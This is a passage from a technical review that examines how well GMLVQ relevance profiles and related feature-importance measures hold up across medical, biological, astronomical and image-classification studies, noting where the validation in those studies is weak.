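To test the classifier fairly, Bancos, Taylor and colleagues (2020) used patients whose diagnosis was not yet known. For this study, EURINE-ACT, reported in *Urine steroid metabolomics for the differential diagnosis of adrenal incidentalomas*, they recruited people with newly found adrenal masses from 2011 to 2016 and analysed 2,017 of them, from 14 centres in 11 countries. Of these, 98 had adrenocortical carcinoma, 65 had another malignant tumour and the rest had benign ones.

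The design removed several common sources of bias. The laboratory did not know the diagnoses, and the hospitals did not see the urine results, so neither could influence the other. Bancos and colleagues also excluded seven centres that had recruited mainly large and suspicious masses, where the median share of carcinomas was 35%, against 3.9% at the others. One remaining weakness is that pathologists examined tissue from 93% of the carcinomas but only 21% of the adenomas. The study counted the other adenomas as benign because they caused no trouble during follow-up.

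Bancos and colleagues had switched to a faster laboratory technique that measures 15 steroids, and they trained a new GMLVQ classifier on data from 139 earlier patients, 40 of them with carcinoma. They used its score to sort patients into three risk groups.

| Urine result | Carcinomas | All other tumours | Share that were carcinomas |
|---|---|---|---|
| High risk | 83 | 157 | 34.6% |
| Moderate risk | 13 | 655 | 1.9% |
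| Low risk | 2 | 1,107 | 0.2% |

The AUC was 0.946, close to the 2011 figure, which is strong evidence that the classifier works on new patients. The risk labels were less accurate. Bancos and colleagues had set the cutoffs so that "high risk" would mean a probability of carcinoma above 65%, but the observed share of carcinomas in that group was about half that, probably because 29% of the training patients had carcinomas, compared with only 5% of the new patients.

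The test was most useful in combination with scans. Among the 2,017 people, 247 had a tumour of at least 4 cm and a suspicious scan, and 95 of these had carcinoma. Of the 247, 106 also had a high-risk urine result, and 81 of those had carcinoma. Requiring the urine result removed 127 of the 152 false alarms. It also excluded 14 people with carcinoma, but the test rated 12 of them as moderate risk, and doctors would still follow them up.

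The classifier rated only seven of the 65 other malignant tumours as high risk, so it did not detect cancer in general. This is unsurprising, because its training data contained only the carcinomas and adenomas it learned to distinguish.

All these figures evaluate the score, which combines 15 steroids, not the order in which GMLVQ ranks them. Correlated features allow many relevance profiles to produce nearly the same scores, so a high AUC cannot single out one profile. The study also did not test the nine-steroid panel of 2011, because it used a different set of measurements and a newly trained matrix.

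Bancos and colleagues could have tested the ranking by shuffling one steroid's values and counting the patients who changed risk group, by retraining without that steroid, or by retraining on different samples of the 139 patients. The main article reports none of these checks. Users can reasonably trust the test, but the results from the 2,017 patients show almost nothing about which steroid matters fourth most.

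### Leukaemia in blood samples

Biehl, Bunte and Schneider (2013) did test their ranking, at least roughly, in a smaller study, *Analysis of Flow Cytometry Data by Matrix Relevance Learning Vector Quantization*. It describes their entry in a public competition to detect acute myeloid leukaemia, a cancer of the blood. Flow cytometry measures thousands of single cells per person, recording how each scatters light and how much of various proteins it carries on its surface. They reduced each of 31 such markers to six numbers, such as the mean and the spread over all the cells, which gave 186 features per person.

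A classifier trained on 179 people, 23 of them with leukaemia, then scored 180 new people and gave the 20 highest scores to exactly the 20 who had leukaemia. Several other teams achieved the same perfect result with different features and classifiers. Many sets of features were evidently sufficient for the diagnosis, so the perfect result isn't evidence for any particular ranking of the features.

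Seven markers supplied most of the top features: cell size, the graininess of the cell's interior, and the proteins CD10, CD15, CD16, CD34 and CD117. To check the ranking, Biehl and colleagues tested the trained classifier with only 18 features at a time, without retraining it. The top 18 gave a nearly perfect AUC on the test set, but so did those ranked 19 to 36, and those ranked 37 to 54 gave an excellent one. Performance then declined, and the lowest-ranked groups did no better than chance.

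The profile therefore broadly separated useful features from useless ones, but the order within the top 54 made little difference. Even this result does not fully test what the full classifier relies on, because the AUC depends only on the order of the patients' scores. Features with tiny weights can achieve a high AUC on their own but hardly affect a decision when the top 18 are present.

Biehl and colleagues took more care over the profile than most. They removed the null space of the training data before interpreting the relevances, which left the order of the test patients unchanged. They also averaged their final results over 50 training runs. All the runs used the same 179 people and started close to the same point, with prototypes near the class averages and Ω near the identity matrix. The averaging removes the effect of a random start, but it doesn't address how the results depend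 on the choice of patients, which is the bigger worry with only 23 cases of leukaemia.

They checked the top markers against the medical literature and found that several were familiar signs of the disease. They also warned readers not to make too much of this, because the markers differ between subtypes and the data set probably contained only some subtypes. The protein HLA-DR, for example, was higher in their leukaemia prototype than in the healthy one, but some forms of the disease lack it.

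One person in the data, patient 116, was labelled "leukaemia", but classifiers trained without this patient always assigned the healthy label. The patient also lay among the healthy people on a plot of the two leading eigenvectors. Longer training eventually made the classifier match the label but increased the errors on other people, so Biehl and colleagues stopped training early. They could not find out whether the label was wrong or the case was unusual, but either would be a reason for a doctor to review the file.

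### Which residues fold first

Proteins are chains of amino acids that fold into a definite shape. The positions in the chain where folding starts are called early folding residues. In *Application of an interpretable classification model on Early Folding Residues*, Bittrich, Kaden and colleagues (2019) trained GMLVQ to recognize them. Their data covered 3,266 residues from 30 proteins, with 27 features for each residue, and 482 of the residues fold early.

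This task was much harder than the leukaemia one. GMLVQ's best AUC in ten-fold cross-validation was 0.77, compared with 0.65 for a random forest and 0.63 for a support vector machine. At that setting GMLVQ found 72% of the early residues, but only 28% of the residues it flagged were early. All these figures may be somewhat optimistic, because each feature is an average over nine neighbouring positions. The article does not mention whether the folds keep whole proteins together. If they do not, a test residue can share most of its measurements with a training residue.

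Three features ranked highest in the relevance profile. The first measures how close a residue is to all others in the network of hydrophobic (water-avoiding) contacts. The second is the share of disordered structure around the residue, which is low for early residues. The third, betweenness, counts the shortest paths in the contact network that pass through the residue. Bittrich and colleagues conclude that early residues lie in ordered regions and are well connected in the protein's core.

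This agrees with earlier research, as they point out, but some of that research used the same database of folding experiments, so the agreement is not fully independent. They also retrained the classifier on only the top five features and called its performance similar. Recall, the share of early residues found, rose from 73% to 78%, while the AUC fell from 0.74 to 0.69. So the five features preserve much of the performance but lose some of the information needed to rank the residues.

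They write that it is "coincidental" which network feature the profile highlights, since several measure nearly the same thing in slightly different networks. A comparison with the random forest supports this. Both methods ranked the share of disordered structure second and a computed energy value fourth or fifth. But betweenness, which GMLVQ ranked third, was only fifteenth for the random forest. The forest's top feature was closeness in the network of all contacts, which GMLVQ ranked seventh.

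Both methods rank a version of closeness first, so the evidence is stronger for closeness in general than for either version. The lower ranks mean very little. The seventh feature scored 0.012 and the twenty-third scored 0.009, so a slight change in training could reorder everything between them. Bittrich and colleagues do not report relevances averaged over repeated training, which would have shown how often this happens.

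### Brain scans and the hospitals that made them

All these checks can fail when something other than the disease distinguishes the classes. The 2025 brain-scan study *IRMA* deliberately set up such a case. Its scans show how much sugar each part of the brain consumes, a pattern that differs between Alzheimer's disease, Parkinson's disease and dementia with Lewy bodies. Differences in scanners and image processing between hospitals also leave a pattern in the scans.

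The researchers summarized each scan by 31 features. The training set had 38 Parkinson's patients from Genoa, 40 Lewy body patients from Tel Aviv and 34 Alzheimer's patients from Groningen. Since all the patients with a given disease came from one hospital, a classifier could identify the disease by recognizing the hospital. In the test set, the Parkinson's and Lewy body patients came from Groningen and the Alzheimer's patients from an American database, so a classifier that relied on recognizing the hospital would make errors.

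To find the hospital pattern, they trained GMLVQ on scans from 120 healthy people, about 30 from each of the four sources, to predict where each scan came from. Balanced accuracy was 0.72, where chance is 0.25. The abstract calls this almost perfect, which overstates the result. As in IRMA, they repeatedly removed the leading direction and retrained until accuracy reached chance, which took six rounds. They then trained the disease classifier in the remaining 25 dimensions.

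| Disease classifier | Balanced accuracy, cross-validation | Balanced accuracy, test patients |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.78 | 0.41 |
| Six hospital directions removed | 0.69 | 0.59 |

Chance is 0.33 here, so the uncorrected classifier was nearly useless on the test patients despite doing well in cross-validation. Cross-validation could not reveal the problem because every fold had the same link between disease and hospital. The correction reduced the share of Groningen's Lewy body patients whom the classifier diagnosed with Alzheimer's from 39% to 9%. All its Alzheimer's training scans came from that hospital. Two standard methods that shift and rescale each hospital's features reached 0.57 and 0.52 on the test patients. With only 79 patients, the corrected classifier's advantage of 0.02 over the better of them is too small to be strong evidence that it is better.

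The correction would be of little use if it also removed information about the disease. To test for this, the researchers trained classifiers on patients from a single source, where differences between hospitals cannot help classification. After correction, accuracy stayed at 0.66 in Groningen and 0.75 in Genoa, and went from 0.97 to 0.96 in Tel Aviv. In the American data it fell from 0.91 to 0.86, so the correction removed some disease information there.

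The researchers also measured the angles between the six hospital directions and the two directions the disease classifier used. Without correction, the angles were 40 and 55 degrees, so about 46% of the classifier's plane lay within the hospital directions (the average of the squared cosines). For a classifier trained only on Groningen patients, the angles were 60 and 70 degrees and the share was about 18%, close to the 19% (6/31) expected for two random directions. The signs of disease in Groningen therefore overlapped with the hospital pattern no more than chance would predict, which supports the researchers' view that the correction spared most of the disease information.

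A relevance profile from the uncorrected classifier could have been faithful and stable, because the classifier did use those features and retraining on similar samples would probably have selected them again. An expert might not have noticed anything wrong either. Healthy people scanned in Genoa and Tel Aviv appeared to have lower activity in the front of the brain than healthy people scanned in Groningen, and a neurologist could easily have mistaken that difference for a sign of disease. The problem came to light because the data included hospital labels and healthy people from each hospital.

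Because the correction relies on healthy people, it can remove only differences that appear in them. The Parkinson's patients from Genoa had been ill for a median of one year and those from Groningen for four, and the correction cannot remove any effect of this gap on the scans. Conversely, if the healthy groups differ in some real way, such as age or ancestry, the correction treats that as a scanner effect and removes it.

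### Two groups of patients, two sets of profiles

Whereas the brain-scan researchers wanted to remove a difference between groups, Canducci and colleagues looked for one by asking whether the same features indicate a health condition in two populations. They trained many classifiers in each population, then trained another classifier to tell the two sets of relevance profiles apart.

The first test used artificial data with four informative features in one population and four different ones in the other. When the class averages differed by only a quarter of a standard deviation on the strongest features, single profiles were still noisy, but the second classifier identified roughly all eight informative features. When the difference was a hundredth of a standard deviation, it also assigned relevance to uninformative features.

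Their theory makes it possible to work out how large a difference the method can see. Suppose the classes differ along the first feature in population A, and along a direction turned by an angle α towards the second feature in population B. If training keeps exactly those directions, the profiles are (1, 0) and (cos²α, sin²α), and the distance between them is

√2 sin²α.

This is 0.35 for a 30-degree turn but only 0.04 for a 10-degree turn, so small changes in a disease's pattern barely alter the profile.

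A relevance profile can stay the same even when a condition's effects differ greatly between populations, because relevances have no sign. If a condition raises two steroids equally in population A, but raises the first and lowers the second in population B, both profiles can be (0.5, 0.5), as in the earlier example of a sum and a difference. Comparing decision weights would reveal the change.

Canducci and colleagues then applied the method to 1,240 patients with benign adrenal tumours, using levels of 17 steroids in their urine. They divided the patients into two populations by how much excess cortisol they produced and tried to predict which patients had a certain health condition. Because the classes were unequal, they drew 100 balanced subsets from each population and trained GMLVQ on each subset.

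People with and without the condition overlapped considerably within each population, but the second classifier still separated the two sets of profiles accurately. The consistent result was therefore the contrast between the populations, not the prediction of the condition in either one. Canducci and colleagues say that the steroids behind this contrast fit current knowledge of how the body makes steroids. Readers cannot check this because the article labels the steroids S1 to S17 and does not name the condition. It also does not quantify how much each steroid's relevance varied over the 100 subsets.

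The profiles from one population may also resemble each other because of how Canducci and colleagues drew the subsets. Suppose 100 patients in a population have the condition and 500 do not. Every balanced subset then contains the same 100 patients with the condition, plus a changing selection from the other 500. The 100 profiles from that population will resemble each other partly because they share those patients, along with any chance peculiarities those patients have. This could not happen in the artificial tests, because the researchers generated new data for every run.

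A simple control would be to divide one population at random into two halves, treat them as two populations, and repeat the whole procedure. If the second classifier can also tell the halves apart, its success with the real populations may reflect which patients happened to be in each sample. The article does not report this control.

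## Comparisons with other importance measures and with learned features

Users can also check a relevance profile against another measure of importance. Few researchers have done this for LVQ methods. A recent comparison from astronomy found partial agreement with a random forest, as the protein study did.

### Two rankings of the same galaxy clusters

Kim, Canducci and colleagues (2026), in *New classification method for the dynamical state of galaxy clusters*, use six indicators to tell whether a galaxy cluster merged recently, merged long ago or remained undisturbed. To check their main classifier's ranking of the indicators, they also trained two other kinds of model, a random forest and GRLVQ, on the same simulated clusters. They preferred GRLVQ to GMLVQ because it doesn't combine features, which makes the rankings easier to compare.

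They trained 500 GRLVQ classifiers, each with five prototypes per class, on random subsamples and kept the top 40%. For the forest, they computed permutation importance by shuffling one feature's values among the examples and measuring how much worse the classifier did. They repeated this 200 times.

The forest and GRLVQ both gave the top rank to the stellar mass gap, which compares the cluster's two brightest galaxies. The forest's second feature was the centre offset, the distance from the brightest galaxy to the centre of the cluster's stellar mass. GRLVQ ranked the offset fourth, and its second feature was sparsity, which measures how widely the stellar mass is spread. Kim and colleagues find the overall similarity reassuring but the offset's fourth place somewhat unexpected, because several earlier studies, like the forest, ranked it second.

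The agreement supports the top rank, but the disagreement is hard to interpret because the comparison changes both the classifier and the measure. The forest's scores also come from shuffling the training examples, which a forest can fit very closely, so they may partly reflect features that the forest used to memorize individual clusters. Computing permutation importance for the GRLVQ classifiers on held-out clusters would have separated these explanations.

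Canducci and colleagues ran their two-population method once with GMLVQ and once with a linear support vector machine, whose squared weights served as a nearly equivalent measure of relevance. On the artificial data, both versions separated the two sets of profiles better than they separated the original classes. This result is therefore not unique to GMLVQ, though the test is weak because both methods draw linear borders here.

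### Three correct answers about one classifier

Measures can also disagree about a single trained classifier. The Shapley value, another common measure besides permutation importance, comes from game theory and divides one prediction among the features. The method reveals the input's feature values one at a time, records how much each changes the expected score, and averages these changes over all possible orders. *Standard audiogram classification from loudness scaling data* (2025) uses Shapley values to show each feature's effect on individual hearing records, and permutation importance to show how much accuracy is lost when that feature's values are shuffled.

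*Machine Learning Workflow to Explain Black-box Models for Early Alzheimer's Disease Classification* (2022) compares Shapley values with two other importance measures. For a random forest, Shapley values had a correlation of 0.82 with permutation importance but only 0.35 with the forest's built-in importance scores. For XGBoost, another method that combines decision trees, the correlations were 0.41 with permutation importance and 0.82 with the built-in scores. Each comparison used the same model and features, so the choice of measure caused the disagreement.

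This can happen in GMLVQ. Suppose five features each average 3 in class A and −3 in class B, with independent noise of standard deviation 1. The classes are the same size, and the classifier uses the sum of the features. Each feature then has a relevance of 0.2.

Shuffling one feature gives an example from class A a value from class B half the time, which lowers its sum from about 15 to about 9. That is still four standard deviations above the border at zero, so accuracy stays at practically 100% and the permutation importance is about zero. The same holds for each of the five features, although shuffling all of them together would reduce accuracy to chance.

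For a typical example, each feature's Shapley value is a fifth of the score. For an example with the values (3, 3, 3, 3, 0), the fifth feature contributes nothing and the others contribute a quarter each. The three measures describe different things: a feature's weight in the distance, the accuracy lost when that feature alone fails, and its share of one prediction.

For GMLVQ with two prototypes and one matrix, Shapley values need no special software. If the method fills in unrevealed features independently of the revealed ones, revealing feature j always changes the score by

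bⱼ(xⱼ − x̄ⱼ),

where x̄ⱼ is the feature's average. The order makes no difference, so this is the Shapley value. It is also the exact contribution derived earlier, measured from the average example. When Λ has a single direction and the standardized features have similarly shaped distributions, averaging the sizes of these contributions ranks the features in the same order as the relevance profile. Close agreement between the two would then follow from the algebra and would not be independent confirmation.

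Searches of arXiv found no study that compares GMLVQ relevances with Shapley values on the same data.

Permutation importance and the simple Shapley formula share the relevance profile's ambiguity when features are correlated. In the earlier example, where the second feature is an exact copy of the first, the weights (0.8, 0, 0.6) and (2.8, −2, 0.6) give identical results on the training data. Yet shuffling the second feature has no effect on the classifier with the first set of weights and badly disrupts the other.

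Another version of the Shapley value uses the correlations to predict the unrevealed features. It assigns 0.4x₁ to each copy under both sets of weights, which removes the ambiguity. But it also assigns credit to the second feature even when the classifier's weight on it is zero, so the values partly reflect the data.

### Keeping or deleting the top features

A more direct check is to remove features and measure accuracy. If a classifier still works with only its top-ranked features, those features are sufficient. If accuracy drops sharply when they are deleted and the classifier is retrained, the remaining features cannot replace them. When an informative feature has an exact copy, keeping either one is sufficient, but deleting just one does no harm because the retrained classifier can use the other.

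Nolte, Wang and colleagues (2019) ran a version of the first test in *Galaxy classification*. Their data described 1,295 galaxies of five types, using 377 features from five catalogues. They trained GMLVQ on each catalogue and kept the highest-ranked features that together accounted for half of the relevance. With these features combined, GMLVQ classified 70% of the galaxies correctly, slightly better than with all 377.

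They also trained random forests, but compared only the two methods' accuracy, not their feature rankings. The forest was about as accurate with the features GMLVQ had selected as with all 377. This is good evidence that the selection was useful, because it worked for a very different type of classifier.

The forest's accuracy with the selected features is weaker evidence that the ranking was right. GMLVQ selected the features using the same galaxies that later tested the forest, which could make the selection look better than it is. The study also didn't compare the selection with a random one of the same size. Many of the measurements overlap, such as several percentiles of the same estimated quantity, so a random selection might have done nearly as well. Nolte and colleagues warn that other combinations of features may achieve the same accuracy. Removing the selected features and retraining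 would have tested this.

### Feature weights for every training example

A single relevance profile applies to all inputs, even if different features matter in different regions. Local GMLVQ instead gives each prototype its own matrix. *Interpretable Locally Adaptive Nearest Neighbors* (Göpfert, Wersing and Hammer, 2021) goes further and gives every training example its own feature weights.

Their method, LANN, classifies an input using the five nearest training examples instead of prototypes. Each example votes for its class with strength 1/d, where d is its distance from the input under that example's own feature weights. Training adjusts only these neighbours' weights. A neighbour with the right label gains weight on the features where it closely matches the input, and one with the wrong label gains weight on the features where it differs most. To explain a prediction, the user looks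 at the weights of the five neighbours.

They tested accuracy on 14 data sets with ten-fold cross-validation. The table shows six of them.

| Data | Nearest neighbours, ordinary distance | LMNN, one matrix | Local GMLVQ | LANN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adrenal tumours | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| Breast cancer | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| Image regions | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Ionosphere radar | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.90 |
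| Outdoor objects | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| Wine | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.63 | 0.96 |

Rounded to two decimals, LANN's results were better than LMNN's on seven of the 14 data sets, equal on six and worse on one, so local weights seem to help on some problems and rarely hurt. An earlier conference version, Göpfert, Wersing and Hammer's *Locally Adaptive Nearest Neighbors*, covered five of these data sets.

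The comparison with local GMLVQ is less convincing. Local GMLVQ reached an accuracy of only 0.63 on wine, where ordinary nearest neighbours reach 0.95, which suggests that its training went wrong. On the adrenal data, GMLVQ with a single matrix did much better in the 2011 study.

There is much less evidence about the weights themselves. The artificial data set had known informative features, but Göpfert and colleagues report only accuracy on it. For breast cancer, they averaged the weights within each class, found different averages for benign and malignant samples, and noted that the results fit the earlier relevance bounds. This agreement is weak evidence because the bounds had ruled out none of the 30 features. Göpfert and colleagues acknowledge that there are no known correct local relevances to compare with.

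LANN's weights may also be unstable. On the adrenal data, it would have to learn 4,704 weights (32 for each patient) from 147 diagnoses. If an example is rarely a neighbour of other examples, its weights stay close to their starting values, and a user could mistake them for something learned from the data.

A second experiment mapped data, including an artificial set of points inside or outside five cylinders that point in different directions. For a cylinder along the first axis, only the second and third coordinates determine whether a point is inside, so the useful features change from one cylinder to another. Maps based on a single matrix, from GMLVQ or LMNN, worked poorly here, while LANN's map kept the inside points together. But the researchers trained on all the points they mapped, so LANN's map doesn't show how well its local weights would work on new data.

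### GMLVQ on learned features

All these measures are informative only if each feature means something to the user. A single pixel usually doesn't, so researchers often let a neural network compute features from an image first. Veen, Hadjichristodoulou and Biehl combined GMLVQ with an autoencoder in *Interpreting Hybrid AI through Autodecoded Latent Space Entities* (2024). An autoencoder is a neural network with an encoder that compresses an image into a short list of numbers, called its code, and a decoder that rebuilds the image from the code. The researchers trained GMLVQ on the codes and passed its prototypes through the decoder to display them as images.

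The experiments used handwritten digits from the MNIST data set, with each image compressed from 784 pixels to five or ten numbers. Accuracy was 0.995 for zeros against ones and 0.949 for twos against threes. When zeros and ones formed one class and twos and threes the other, accuracy was 0.915 with one prototype per class and 0.929 with two. The single prototypes looked like two digits superimposed. With two per class, the prototypes showed the individual digits, although the labels did not distinguish them.

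The relevance profile is harder to translate. Each number in the code can depend on many pixels at once, so a relevance of 0.6 for the third number does not identify any part of the image. The numbers are also partly arbitrary. Mixing them with an invertible matrix and undoing the mixing at the start of the decoder would leave the rebuilt images the same but change the relevance profile.

Veen and colleagues therefore decoded the leading eigenvector u as if it were the code of an image. But an eigenvector is a direction, and a decoder D expects a point. The change in the image as the code moves from a prototype w along u is

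[D(w + εu) − D(w)] / ε, for a small step ε,

which generally differs from D(u) and can vary from one prototype to another. A non-linear decoder can also turn u and −u into very different pictures, although they mean the same thing to GMLVQ.

As a check, they compared the decoded eigenvector with the difference between the two decoded prototypes, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions. The similarity ranged from 0.965 for zeros against ones to 0.539 for fours against fives. They suggest that low similarity may go with low accuracy, but the figures they print offer little support. Of the two grouped tasks, the one with lower accuracy (0.915 against 0.940) had the higher similarity (0.943 against 0.807). Low similarity is also not necessarily a fault, because decision weights need not match the prototype difference.

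A more basic problem is that the decoder plays no part in classification. A pixel affects the decision only through the encoder. Suppose a corner pixel is black in every training image. The decoder will output black for it, but the encoder's output might still change a lot if a new image had a bright dot there. The decoded eigenvector would not show this sensitivity.

### How much the decoder distorts

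Hadjichristodoulou (2024), in *Dimensionality Reduction and Classification in High-Dimensional Data*, provides a numerical test in a master's thesis. He decoded the eigenvectors uₖ, with eigenvalues λₖ, and built a relevance matrix for the pixels,

Σₖ λₖ D(uₖ) D(uₖ)ᵀ.

Together with the decoded prototypes, this matrix can classify images directly, without the encoder. If the translation were accurate, the new classifier would make the same decisions as the original. He tried two network designs and two output functions for the decoder, the sigmoid (values between 0 and 1) and the hyperbolic tangent (values between −1 and 1). The table shows the fraction of training images on which the two classifiers agreed. Guessing would give about 0.5.

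| Network design and decoder output | Digits, 0 or 1 | Clothing, bag or trousers |
|---|---|---|
| With a fully connected layer, sigmoid | 0.833 | 0.903 |
| With a fully connected layer, hyperbolic tangent | 0.980 | 0.706 |
| Convolutions only, sigmoid | 0.683 | 0.571 |
| Convolutions only, hyperbolic tangent | 0.994 | 0.989 |

The original classifier had an accuracy of at least 0.991 in all eight cases, so high accuracy did not indicate a good translation. Hadjichristodoulou suggests that the hyperbolic tangent works better because it allows negative values. This may be part of the reason, but the hyperbolic tangent did worse on the clothing images when used with a fully connected layer. With all ten digits, the best design agreed with the original classifier on 86% of images, or 89% with five prototypes per class.

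Part of the distortion may come from how the thesis converts between scales. GMLVQ works on standardized codes, and to undo the standardization, the thesis multiplies the matrix by the standard deviations of the code entries. It would have to divide by them to keep the distances the same.

Even 99% agreement is limited evidence about which pixels matter, because two classifiers can agree on clear images of zeros and ones while relying on different parts of them. Changing the pixels that the decoded matrix marks as relevant would directly test whether they matter.

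Decoded prototypes can also be unreadable. On small colour photographs of horses and ships, the prototypes were blurs that closely resembled the average image of each class. With 256 numbers in the code and ten prototypes per class, some horses became recognizable, including separate prototypes for horses facing left and right, but the ships did not. This setup reached 88.3% accuracy, compared with 33.7% for a code of 64 numbers and one prototype per class. Guessing would give 50%, so the lower figure suggests a fault in that run or its evaluation.

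In both autoencoder studies, the researchers themselves judged whether the pictures were easy to interpret. Neither study tested whether the pictures helped other people predict the classifier's decisions or spot its mistakes. A clear picture of a digit is weak evidence of a good explanation, because the decoder is trained to produce realistic digits regardless of what the classifier does with the code.
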